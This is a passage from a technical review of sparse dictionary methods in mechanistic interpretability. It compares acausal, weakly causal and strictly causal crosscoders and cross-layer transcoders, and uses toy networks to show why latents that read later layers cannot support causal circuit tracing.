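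Lindsey and colleagues also found that, at equal training compute, weakly causal crosscoders reached a slightly worse loss than separate SAEs and a slightly better one than acausal crosscoders. However, they needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the loss of acausal crosscoders.

The vector counts reconcile these two results. A weakly causal crosscoder with three to four times as many latents has between 31.5 and 42 vectors for every 36 in the acausal one, so the two need about the same amount of compute. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain why it needs the extra latents, but the mask may be the reason. Suppose two successive MLPs build a feature together. A latent that reads the stream after the first MLP gets only a partial version of the feature, while a latent that reads after the second can't write to the earlier layer. The weakly causal crosscoder may therefore need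 both latents where an acausal crosscoder needs one.

Lindsey and colleagues got these first results with a fairly naive training implementation. They pointed out that sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip multiplications by zero, would change the ranking. The encoder has to compute a value for every latent to determine which are active, but the decoder uses only the vectors of the active latents, usually a tiny fraction of the total.

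In SAEs and acausal crosscoders, half of the vectors belong to the decoder, so skipping inactive latents when decoding can at most halve the compute for a forward pass. In a weakly causal crosscoder for 18 layers, the decoder accounts for an average of 9.5 of the 10.5 vectors per latent. If decoding took no compute, a weakly causal latent would need as much compute as an SAE latent, while an acausal latent would still need 18 encoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues thought that weakly causal crosscoders might then beat SAEs at equal compute, but they did not report a test.

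### Causal crosscoders since 2024

McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels to train the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. If every layer has the same number of latents, the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the compute in a naive implementation. With sparse kernels, compute grew only about linearly. But the kernels do not reduce the number of weights, so the researchers also had to split the decoders across many devices.

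The collection includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers the residual stream at four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the model's depth. The dictionaries have between about 64,000 and one million latents, with a target L0 of 50 or 150. With four layers, a weakly causal latent has an average of 3.5 encoder and decoder vectors in total, compared with eight for an acausal latent. The collection also includes cross-layer transcoders trained on all layers of the two smallest models, with about 256,000 or 512,000 latents.

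To save time, they built the crosscoders' initial weights from SAEs they had already trained. Joining the SAEs directly would have filled the dictionary with duplicate features, so they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards, and each time they chose a latent, they ruled out the later latents whose encoders best matched its decoder vector. Training started with a high L0 and lowered it to the target over 50,000 steps.

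In the example McDougall and colleagues show, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their initial directions. They take this as a sign that the SAE latents were already good approximations of what the crosscoder needed. It could also mean that training settled near its starting point, and only a comparison with randomly initialised crosscoders could rule that out. The paper does not compare weakly causal crosscoders with acausal ones either, so it provides no evidence on whether the three- to fourfold gap in dictionary size persists in larger models.

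In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a larger weakly causal crosscoder, with 10 million latents, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They found ten latents in the first two layers that track the number of characters since the last line break. One responds at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the latents' ranges widen as the count rises. Each latent computes its activation from the residual stream at a single point, so the researchers could treat it as a simple detector for that point in the network. An acausal latent with the same firing pattern might have depended on activations from much later layers.

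Size remains an obstacle for strictly causal crosscoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, estimates that one for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and about one billion parameters, would have 27.4 billion parameters with 98,304 latents per layer. The estimate counts 16 encoders and the 120 decoders that connect different layers, but omits the decoder from each layer to its own MLP output. Including those 16 decoders would bring the total to 30.6 billion.

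*Cross-Layer TopK* fixes the number of active latents per token, which makes sparse decoding easier to implement. On 128 GPUs, this reduced the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. Part of the speedup came from dividing the weights differently among the GPUs, since a version that did this but still included inactive latents in the multiplication took 0.55 seconds.

The same experiments show that a causal mask affects where latents become active. The transcoder covered all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base and could distribute 360 active latents per token freely across them. Layer 3 received 13.8 on average and layer 36 only 0.9. The later layers were harder to reconstruct, so difficulty does not explain this allocation. With a fixed allowance of ten latents per layer, around 25 per cent of the variance was unexplained in most of the last ten layers, compared with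 only about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few. A single early latent can write to many later layers, whereas a latent at layer 36 can help only there. Compared with the fixed allowance, free allocation lowered the average unexplained variance from 27.6 to 27.1 per cent but made reconstruction worse in the last nine layers.

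## Do crosscoder latents really span several layers?

An acausal crosscoder allows every latent to read from and write to every layer, but training determines which layers a latent uses. The 2024 experiments looked at where latents write. In 2026, *fmxcoders* also measured where they read and found a much narrower span.

### The 18-layer comparison with SAEs

In their 18-layer comparison, Lindsey and colleagues gave the crosscoder and the SAEs the same L1 coefficient and chose the best dictionary size and training length for each compute budget. The crosscoder needed about twice the compute to match the SAEs' loss, but it reached a much lower loss with the same total number of latents and described the whole model with far fewer active latents.

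The lower loss is evidence that the layers share structure. A crosscoder latent has only one activation per token, so it can reduce the error at several layers only if parts of those layers' activations vary together. If the 18 layers had nothing in common, each latent would be useful at only one layer, and the crosscoder would do no better than SAEs with the same total number of latents.

A crosscoder could in principle use far fewer active latents than per-layer SAEs. If a token involves 40 features, each present at all 18 layers, the SAEs need 720 active latents to represent them and an ideal crosscoder needs 40. Real features don't all persist from the first layer to the last, so the actual reduction is smaller.

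### How norms and directions change with depth

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across the layers to see how far each latent extends. For most latents, the norm peaked at one layer and declined on both sides of it. Sometimes the decline was abrupt, which suggests a feature confined to a few layers. More often it was gradual, and many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers.

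A gradual rise in decoder norm could come from cross-layer superposition, where several layers build a feature together, or from one layer producing the feature and the next amplifying it. Decoder norms can't distinguish the two, and Lindsey and colleagues thought that doing so would ideally take circuit analysis, which traces how the model computes the feature.

The decoder vectors also changed direction across layers. For most latents, the direction was much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but it still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. One latent's direction changed over about the same layers where its norm faded. Another kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was appreciable. A third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

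If the residual stream only carried a feature forward, the feature's direction would stay the same. Another experiment in the same note suggests that MLPs cause some of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. They selected the latents with between 30 and 70 per cent of their decoder norm on the output side, which represent features present both before the MLP and in its output. Each latent's two decoder directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. MLPs thus seem to write many existing features back into the stream along a different direction. Adding this output to the stream changes the features' overall directions.

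### Norm coherence and functional coherence

A decoder norm measures how much a latent writes to a layer, but not whether the latent needs that layer to detect its feature. *fmxcoders* introduces a separate score for each. For a crosscoder on $L$ layers, the norm coherence of latent $i$ is

$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2}.$$

It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and $L$ if its decoder norms are equal at all layers. Functional coherence has the same form, but it replaces the decoder norm with the effect of hiding a layer from the encoder:

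$$c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}, \qquad S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right].$$

Here $x$ is the set of activation vectors for one token, $M_\ell$ sets the vector from layer $\ell$ to zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change in the latent's activation when layer $\ell$ is zeroed in the crosscoder's input.

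Suppose a latent in a four-layer crosscoder has decoder norms of 0.8, 1, 0.9 and 0.7. Its norm coherence is 3.4, close to the maximum of 4. On some token its encoder rows contribute 1, 8, 2 and 1, and its bias is −2, so its activation is 10. Hiding layer 2 reduces the activation to 2, a relative change of 0.8. Hiding layers 1, 3 and 4 gives changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. If these values are typical of the latent, its functional coherence is

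$$\frac{0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1}{0.8} = 1.5.$$

*fmxcoders* found the same kind of gap in a standard crosscoder on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M. Average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, but average functional coherence was about 2. The latents wrote to nearly all the layers but depended mainly on one or two.

A latent can score the average of 2 without reading exactly two layers. It also scores 2 if one layer dominates and each of the other seven has a seventh of that layer's effect. Because the formula averages over tokens before taking the ratio, a latent that relies on layer 10 for half its tokens and on layer 11 for the other half scores 2 as well. An average of 2 still rules out what the norms suggest, that a typical latent draws about equally on all eight layers.

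### Do the standard crosscoder's latents work worse?

*fmxcoders* compared standard crosscoders with SAEs on four language models by reconstruction error and sparse probing. The probing used six text-classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or judging whether a product review is positive. For each task, the researchers chose the single latent that best separated the classes, then calculated its F1 score on new examples. The table gives the average F1 in per cent and the mean squared error (MSE) of the reconstructions.

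| Model | F1, SAEs | F1, crosscoder | MSE, SAEs | MSE, crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 1.58 | 3.29 |

The crosscoder reconstructed activations less accurately than the SAEs on every model, and on the three larger ones it scored 14 to 18 points lower in probing. On GPT-2 Small it scored about two points higher, mostly because of language identification, where it scored 85.0 and the SAEs scored 67.4. Across the other five tasks, it averaged 64.2 and the SAEs averaged 65.4.

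The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to score each latent for shared meaning and for surface patterns such as punctuation or character type, based on the tokens that activate it most strongly and some surrounding text. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface patterns, and as a surface latent if the reverse was true. Of the 16,384 latents in each standard crosscoder, between 128 and 405 were semantic and between 2,948 and 8,693 were surface latents. This comparison didn't include SAEs, so it doesn't show whether crosscoders find fewer semantic latents than SAEs do.

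*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* compared a crosscoder with an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active, using Llama 3.2 1B. It found about 200 interpretable latents in the crosscoder and more than 3,000 in the SAE. However, a latent counted only if its activation exceeded 15 in enough contexts, and the researchers suspected that a lower threshold would suit crosscoders better. They also had to write their own crosscoder code without guidance on settings. Among the latents that qualified, GPT-4o gave the crosscoder's an average interpretability score of about 3.9 out of 5, roughly the same as the SAE's.

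### Factorised weights and hidden layers

*fmxcoders* traces the problem to two properties of the standard design. The weights for different layers are independent parameters, so nothing links a latent's behaviour at one layer to its behaviour at another. The training loss also doesn't penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. The paper's modified crosscoder, the fmxcoder, changes both properties.

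It first replaces the independent weights with a factorised form. If $E_{j,i,\ell}$ is the encoder weight of latent $i$ for coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$, then

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell),$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices for the coordinate, the latent and the layer, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form with its own matrices. Changing $B_i$ changes latent $i$ at all eight layers, and changing $C_\ell$ changes all latents at layer $\ell$. An update that improves a latent at one layer therefore tends to affect its weights at the others.

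This factorisation, which the paper calls low-rank, saves almost no parameters in the main experiments. For Gemma 2 2B, the matrix $B_i$ has 545 × 32 = 17,440 entries, nearly as many as the 8 × 2,304 = 18,432 encoder weights of a latent in the standard crosscoder. The benefit probably comes more from how the shared matrices link the layers during training than from giving each latent fewer free parameters.

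The other change is to hide layers at random. For each token, the training procedure sets each layer's input to zero with probability $p = 0.05$, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing on

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34$$

per cent of tokens. A latent that reads only one layer loses all its evidence whenever that layer is hidden, whereas a latent that reads several can still respond. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a similar technique, model dropout, so that a dictionary shared by several language models can work with input from only one of them.

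On Pythia-410M, factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2, and so did shrinking the factorised crosscoder to an eighth of its size. Adding masking to factorisation roughly doubled functional coherence. *fmxcoders* reports no such gain from masking without factorisation. According to the paper, masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the weights at layers that a latent already uses, because nothing carries an update to other layers. This explanation seems incomplete, because in a standard crosscoder the gradient for a latent's encoder row at a visible layer is proportional to that layer's activations, even if the row is currently zero. Training can therefore extend a latent to new layers, though it may do so too slowly to matter in a run of this length.

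The modified crosscoders achieved the following results on the same tests.

| Model | F1, factorised | F1, factorised and masked | MSE, factorised | MSE, factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 78.3 | 73.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 74.3 | 68.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.4 | 71.2 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.9 | 73.0 | 2.03 | 2.07 |

Both versions beat the SAEs in probing on all four models. Masking barely affected reconstruction, but it lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. In further runs on Pythia-410M, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 increased functional coherence from about 2 to 4 and reduced F1 by up to 14 points.

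These results are evidence against the idea that crosscoders probe badly because their latents depend on too few layers. On Pythia-410M, factorisation raised F1 by 27 points while functional coherence stayed at about 2, and masking then raised coherence but lowered F1. The standard crosscoder may instead probe badly because it is harder to train well, which would also explain its poor reconstructions.

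The judge classified between 1,195 and 3,319 of the full fmxcoder's latents per model as semantic, 3 to 13 times as many as for the standard crosscoder. But the comparison omits the version without masking, so here too the increase could come from factorisation. The paper also lists ten latents from the two ends of the functional coherence scale in the fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B. One that responds to US states and cities scored 6.9, and one for words such as "regret" and "despise" scored 7.0, while detectors for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. The difference is large, but ten examples from the extremes don't establish how closely coherence and meaning are related across the dictionary.

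### How far do the results generalise?

The main experiments in *fmxcoders* use one training run per variant, one dictionary size and one sparsity setting, and they cover only eight consecutive layers from the middle of each model. Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so one layer may contain nearly everything a latent needs. A crosscoder trained on widely spaced layers could have latents that draw on more layers, or more latents confined to one layer.

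The sparsity rule also affects what decoder norms can show. Lindsey and colleagues used an L1 penalty that grows with decoder norms, so a substantial norm at a distant layer is better evidence that the latent's writing to that layer reduces reconstruction error. *fmxcoders* uses BatchTopK, which does not penalize decoder norms, and this may be part of why norm coherence was so close to its maximum. No one has yet reported functional coherence for a crosscoder like the one Lindsey and colleagues trained.

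Standard crosscoders did much better when Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compared several kinds of dictionary in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They trained the dictionaries on eight language models, including three of the four used in *fmxcoders* (all but Pythia-1.4B), with five random seeds each. They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in the model's predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. On Gemma 2 2B, the divergence was 0.057 for crosscoders, 0.083 for standard SAEs and 0.076 for SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. On Pythia-410M, where crosscoders had scored so badly in probing in *fmxcoders*, it was 0.062, 0.090 and 0.083 respectively.

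Removing the most active latents also changed the predictions more for crosscoders than for either type of SAE, and crosscoder latents were better for steering the sentiment of generated text. The ranking was the same on all eight models, so an unlucky training run can't explain the result.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different things. A reconstruction can have a large squared error and still preserve the information the model uses for its next prediction. An acausal crosscoder may also have an unfair advantage in the KL test, since its reconstruction of an early layer can contain information that the model computes only later. Kaneko and colleagues did not measure functional coherence, and both papers use the standard crosscoder as a baseline for a new method. Taken together, the results show that the standard crosscoder's performance relative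 to SAEs depends heavily on the test, and perhaps on the details of training.

### Does a cross-layer latent have to read several layers?

Functional coherence is a poor test of span for features that persist in the residual stream, because a latent can detect such a feature at one layer and help reconstruct it at many. If the feature is equally clear at layers 9 to 16, the encoder can detect it at layer 12 and the decoder can write it to all eight layers. The weakly causal crosscoders of the previous section work this way by design. Each of their latents reads only one layer, so its functional coherence is exactly 1, however many layers it helps reconstruct.

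The digit detector in Gemma 2 2B may be such a case. Its functional coherence was 1.0 and its norm coherence 5.8. The input already determines whether a token is a digit, and the model may well keep that information available through the middle layers. A latent that reads the information once and writes it everywhere would then describe the feature accurately. The latent could therefore span several layers even if it is uninteresting.

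Reading several layers matters more for a feature that several MLPs build together. Each MLP's output contains only part of the feature, so a crosscoder latent that reads these outputs has to combine them to detect the feature reliably. But the crosscoders in *fmxcoders* read the residual stream, where the later layers already contain the sum of those parts. Their low functional coherence is therefore weak evidence against cross-layer superposition. A crosscoder trained on MLP outputs would be a better test, but *fmxcoders* does not include one.

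High decoder norms don't prove that a feature spans many layers either, because they describe a latent's behaviour over all tokens. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* used a single SAE that could activate the same latent at different layers on different tokens. Over a large sample of tokens, a typical latent was active at a wide range of layers, and the spread within single latents made up 54 to 88 per cent of the total variance in where latents were active. On a single token, a latent was active over a much narrower range of layers, with a variance only about 1 to 10 per cent of that latent's overall variance.

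Suppose a feature appears at layer 9 in one sentence and at layer 14 in another. A crosscoder latent has the same layer profile on every token, so to represent both cases it must write to both layers whenever it is active. Its decoder norms will look broad even though the feature never occupies both layers at once. The multi-layer SAE project began with a crosscoder-like design that joined the layers' activations into one vector. The project abandoned that design partly because it could not show at which layer a latent was active, and partly because attention can change what a token's activations represent between early and late layers.

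A more direct test of span would remove one latent's contribution from the reconstructions, token by token, and measure how much the error rises at each layer. Removing a feature that persists across layers should raise the error at many of them on the same token, whether its latent reads one layer or eight. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor *fmxcoders* reports this measurement. The closest available result, from the small story-writing model in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, is for whole reconstructions rather than single latents. The crosscoder's reconstructions recovered more than 90 per cent of the performance lost by zeroing an MLP at the first layer, but only 13 per cent at the last. Its dictionary may have been too small to reconstruct every layer well.

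## Why can a crosscoder that reads later layers not be used to trace causes?

*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a note on early-stage research, divides the study of circuits into two steps: finding the features a model represents, and working out how representations at earlier layers combine to generate later ones. An acausal crosscoder can help with the first step but is unsuitable for the second, because its latents are computed partly from the later layers that the second step is meant to explain.

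### What a circuit claims

A circuit is an account of which quantities inside a model produce which others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as a causal graph with an input $U$, hidden variables $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and an ordering of those variables. Each variable is a function of its parents in the graph and the input,

$$v_k = f_k(\mathrm{Pa}(v_k), U),$$

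and a path leads from the input to a variable that equals the model's output.

Suppose an acausal latent reads layers 1 and 2. Its activation $z_i$ then depends on both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so in a causal graph the latent must come after layer 2 and can't be a cause of it. This is true even though the latent contributes $z_i d_i^1$ to the reconstruction of layer 1, and layer 1 influences layer 2. An arrow from the latent at layer 1 to layer 2 would be circular, because $z_i$ already depends on $h_2$.

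Lindsey and colleagues' proposal for simplifying circuits relies on latents that each read a single layer. Suppose a latent reads layer 1, writes to all later layers, and excites another latent at layer 10. We can trace the effect back to layer 1, skipping the copies in between, because the first latent's activation depends only on that layer. An acausal latent's activation has no single source layer, and part of it may even come from layers after layer 10.

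### A network that computes "A and B"

A small example shows how this goes wrong. After layer 1, the residual stream is $h_1 = (a, b, 0)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if features A and B are present and 0 if they are not. Layer 2 has one MLP neuron, which computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

and writes it to the third coordinate, so $h_2 = (a, b, c)$. Feature C is therefore present only if both A and B are.

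The obvious dictionary has one latent per feature. The latents for A and B write to both layers, and the latent for C writes only to layer 2. An acausal crosscoder can also learn the following dictionary.

| Latent | Activation | Decoder vector, layer 1 | Decoder vector, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - c)$ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - c)$ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
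| C | $c$ | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Latent C reads only layer 2, but it also writes to layer 1, because A and B are always present there when C is present at layer 2. Latents A and B do not fire when C fires. The reconstructions for all four inputs are exact.

| $a, b$ | Activations of A, B, C | Reconstruction of layer 1 | Reconstruction of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
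| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Training would favour this dictionary over the obvious one because its L1 penalty is lower when both A and B are present, the only case where the two differ. In that case, the obvious dictionary needs three active latents, with a penalty of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 before multiplying by $\lambda$, while this one needs a single latent, with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3} \approx 3.15$.

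Suppose we draw a circuit for the input (1, 1) from the active latents. The diagram has a single arrow, from C at layer 1 to C at layer 2, as if C had simply persisted between layers. A and B are missing because their latents are inactive. In the network itself, A and B cause C, which does not exist at layer 1.

Real crosscoders may well contain such latents, since the latents in *fmxcoders* wrote, on average, to far more layers than they depended on. We can't tell from these averages whether the layers a latent depends on come early or late. If a latent depends only on the first layer it writes to, it is causal in effect, even without a mask. Researchers could settle this by reporting which layers each latent depends on, as well as how many.

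### Replacing the layers in order

One way to test a circuit account is to run the model with reconstructions in place of its own activations, starting at the first layer. We would compute the latents, rebuild layer 1 from them, run the MLP on the rebuilt vector, and continue from there. We can't do this with the dictionary above, because rebuilding layer 1 requires the activation of latent C, which equals $c$, and $c$ isn't available until the MLP has processed layer 1.

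We could avoid this by running the original network first and computing the latents from its recorded activations at both layers. But the rebuilt layer 1 would then depend on a result that the original network had already computed, so the run would no longer test whether the latents could produce that result.

We could also look for a value of $c$ that is consistent with itself. We guess $c$, compute the latents, rebuild layer 1, run the MLP, and require that it return the same $c$. On the input (0, 0), latents A and B are silent and the rebuilt layer 1 is $(c, c, 0)$, so the condition is

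$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2c - 1).$$

This has two solutions, the correct value $c = 0$ and also $c = 1$. In the second, latent C writes A and B into layer 1, the MLP computes C from them, and the latent then reads C. So a dictionary can reconstruct every input perfectly and still allow C to cause itself, which is impossible in a network that runs in one direction.

### Information that arrives later

In this example, layer 1 contains everything needed to determine C, but that may not be true when attention is involved. Suppose only A is present at the current token, and attention brings in B from another token before the MLP runs. Layer 1 is now $(a, 0, 0)$, while layer 2 is still $(a, b, c)$.

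The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) now produce the same vector at layer 1, (1, 0, 0). A crosscoder like the one above, with (1, 0, 0) as latent C's decoder vector for layer 1, reconstructs this vector from latent A for the first input and from latent C for the second. The latents active on a token therefore do not show what layer 1 contains.

If the reconstruction is imperfect, information from later layers can also leak into the reconstructed activations. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for A. When $a = 1$, the reconstruction of layer 1 is (0, 0, 0) if B is absent and (1, 0, 0) if B is present, so it contains information about B that the original vector does not. A model that continues from the reconstructed vector may use this information, which could give an acausal crosscoder an unfair advantage in tests like the one by Kaneko and colleagues.

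### Steering a direction and tracing a computation

Steering with an acausal latent's decoder vector is still a causal experiment. If we add latent C's vector for layer 1, (1, 1, 0), to the network's activations on the input (0, 0), the MLP receives (1, 1, 0) and computes $c = 1$. This shows that moving layer 1 in this direction causes C at layer 2, regardless of where the direction came from.

The vector works because it is the sum of the directions for A and B. Further steering would show this, since adding (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) alone leaves $c$ at zero. The experiment therefore does not show that the network represents C at layer 1 or computes anything with latent C.

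The layer at which we steer also matters. Latent C's vector for layer 1 inserts the causes of C, whereas its vector for layer 2 inserts C itself. Using both would count the effect twice, because the first vector already changes layer 2 from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and adding the second makes it (2, 2, 2). Ameisen and colleagues warn of the same problem with cross-layer transcoders, so causal masks do not remove it.

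Ablation within a fixed reconstruction is harder to interpret. Researchers compute the latents from an ordinary run of the model, remove some of them from the reconstruction, put the rest back into the model and measure the loss. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* did this with an acausal crosscoder for a small story-writing model. For each token and each MLP neuron in the second layer, the researchers removed the latent that contributed most to the neuron's input. This reduced the recovered performance three times as much as removing the second-largest contributor. In a crosscoder trained with an extra penalty to concentrate each neuron's input on one latent, it reduced performance eight times as much.

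Keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the extra penalty. These are real effects of changing the model's activations, but the latent activations came from a complete run, including later layers, and stayed fixed during the ablation. The experiment therefore shows which parts of a reconstruction matter to the model's output, but not what in the network produced them.

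The "A and B" network shows how a causal reading of such an ablation could mislead. On the input (1, 1), setting $a$ to zero in the real network makes C disappear. But removing latent A from the reconstruction of layer 1 changes nothing, because the latent is inactive, while removing latent C makes $c$ fall from 1 to 0. If we read these ablations causally, we would wrongly conclude that C is needed at layer 1 and A is not.

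Checking whether the reconstructions are consistent with each other would not expose the error either. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* checks this in its work on compact proofs by applying the model's own layer to one reconstruction and comparing the result with the next layer's reconstruction. The dictionary above passes perfectly, because the MLP turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1).

### Uses that need no causal order

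Barez and colleagues consider acausal crosscoders useful for studying relationships between features after the fact. A researcher can safely use latent C to find texts in which C occurs, and the latent's access to later layers may help if the feature is only clear there. Comparing which latents fire together, or which layers share latents, doesn't require a causal order either. Lindsey and colleagues used an acausal crosscoder to look for corresponding layers in three models of different sizes.

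The decoder norms of an acausal crosscoder can make a feature seem to emerge earlier than it does. For example, latent C has a norm of $\sqrt{2}$ at layer 1, which correctly reflects that layer 1 differs when C occurs later, but C does not first appear at layer 1.

Crosscoders that compare two models require similar caution. Even if the crosscoder covers only one layer of each model, a latent reads from both, so its activation may depend on something that only one of them computes. The latent can be useful for comparing the models even if it isn't a variable in either model's computation.

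### What a causal mask does not guarantee

With a causal mask, every latent's activation is available as soon as the model has computed the layer the latent reads. We can then replace the layers in order without later information leaking into an earlier reconstruction. But a correct order is a weak requirement, because a graph can meet it without explaining any of the steps between input and output. For example, the definition of a circuit in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* includes a graph with a single hidden variable that computes the whole output from the input.

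In the original version of the example, with A and B both at layer 1, a weakly causal crosscoder can make the same mistake as an acausal one. Its latents can read layer 1 and compute

$$z_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad z_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad z_C = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

These activations are the same as before on the four inputs, so with the same decoder vectors the reconstructions are still exact and the arrow from C at layer 1 is still false. The crosscoder's encoder now computes "A and B" itself, one step before the network does. We can expose the error by switching off the MLP neuron. C would persist if it had already been present at layer 1, but in the real network it disappears. In the version with attention, a weakly causal crosscoder can't compute "A and B" early, because B is not available at layer 1.

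A strictly causal latent can describe this network correctly. It reads $a$ and $b$ before the MLP, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, and predicts only the MLP's output, so its encoder weights show that C depends on A and B. Even with this design, a dictionary may still learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation, and points out that a model of a computation can produce the right outputs by the wrong method.

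His example is a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two terms for each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent specifically for that input, and the usual latents for its three coordinates no longer fired on it. The network itself has no such special case. The transcoder benefits from adding one because a single latent replaces three, much as latent C replaced A, B and a separate C above.

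If we slightly raise the first coordinate of the repeated input, only the first output of the network rises, but the special latent raises all three outputs of the transcoder. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, the special latent disappeared. He knew this network's mechanism in advance, however, and he expects an exact match to be undesirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses.

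Latents that write to several layers can also hide intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". Separate transcoders for each layer showed latents for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, after which latents for the city and the country reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder moved the Copenhagen latents to layer 1, and the diagram no longer showed this interaction. If the model really does use the interaction, the simpler diagram is unfaithful to it, even though all its arrows point forward in time.

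## What can crosscoders contribute to circuit analysis?

Merging the Copenhagen latents into layer 1 may have hidden a real interaction, but it made the circuit much easier to read. In the graph from separate transcoders, one path had seven steps, all Copenhagen latents. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues compare, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter circuits are the main benefit of causal crosscoders.

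### Tracing an effect back to an early layer

Suppose a weakly causal crosscoder has a latent P that reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and a latent Q that reads layer 10. Before the ReLU, Q's activation is $e_Q \cdot h_{10} + b_Q$. If we write $h_{10}$ as the crosscoder's reconstruction plus an error $\varepsilon_{10}$, the first part becomes a sum over latents:

$$e_Q \cdot h_{10} = \sum_i z_i\,(e_Q \cdot d_i^{10}) + e_Q \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{10} + e_Q \cdot \varepsilon_{10}.$$

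If P has an activation of 2 and $e_Q \cdot d_P^{10}$ is 1.5, P contributes 3 to Q. Because P reads only layer 1, we can assign this contribution directly to layer 1, which Lindsey and colleagues call hopping back. Following copies from layer to layer is less reliable because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, one missing copy can break the chain.

The shortcut depends on P's decoder vector at layer 10, which training fits to whatever tends to be in layer 10 when P is active. That may be P's feature carried forward unchanged, something the network computed from P at layer 6, or another feature that only shares a cause with P. The calculation is the same in each case. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the resulting causal description probably differs from that of the underlying model.

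*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a small network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first MLP compute the XORs, and one neuron in the second MLP combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly without ever activating a latent in the second layer. It used only eight latents in the first layer, which acted like a lookup table. The transcoder therefore represents the computation as one step, although the real network needs the neuron in the second MLP to produce the answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps.

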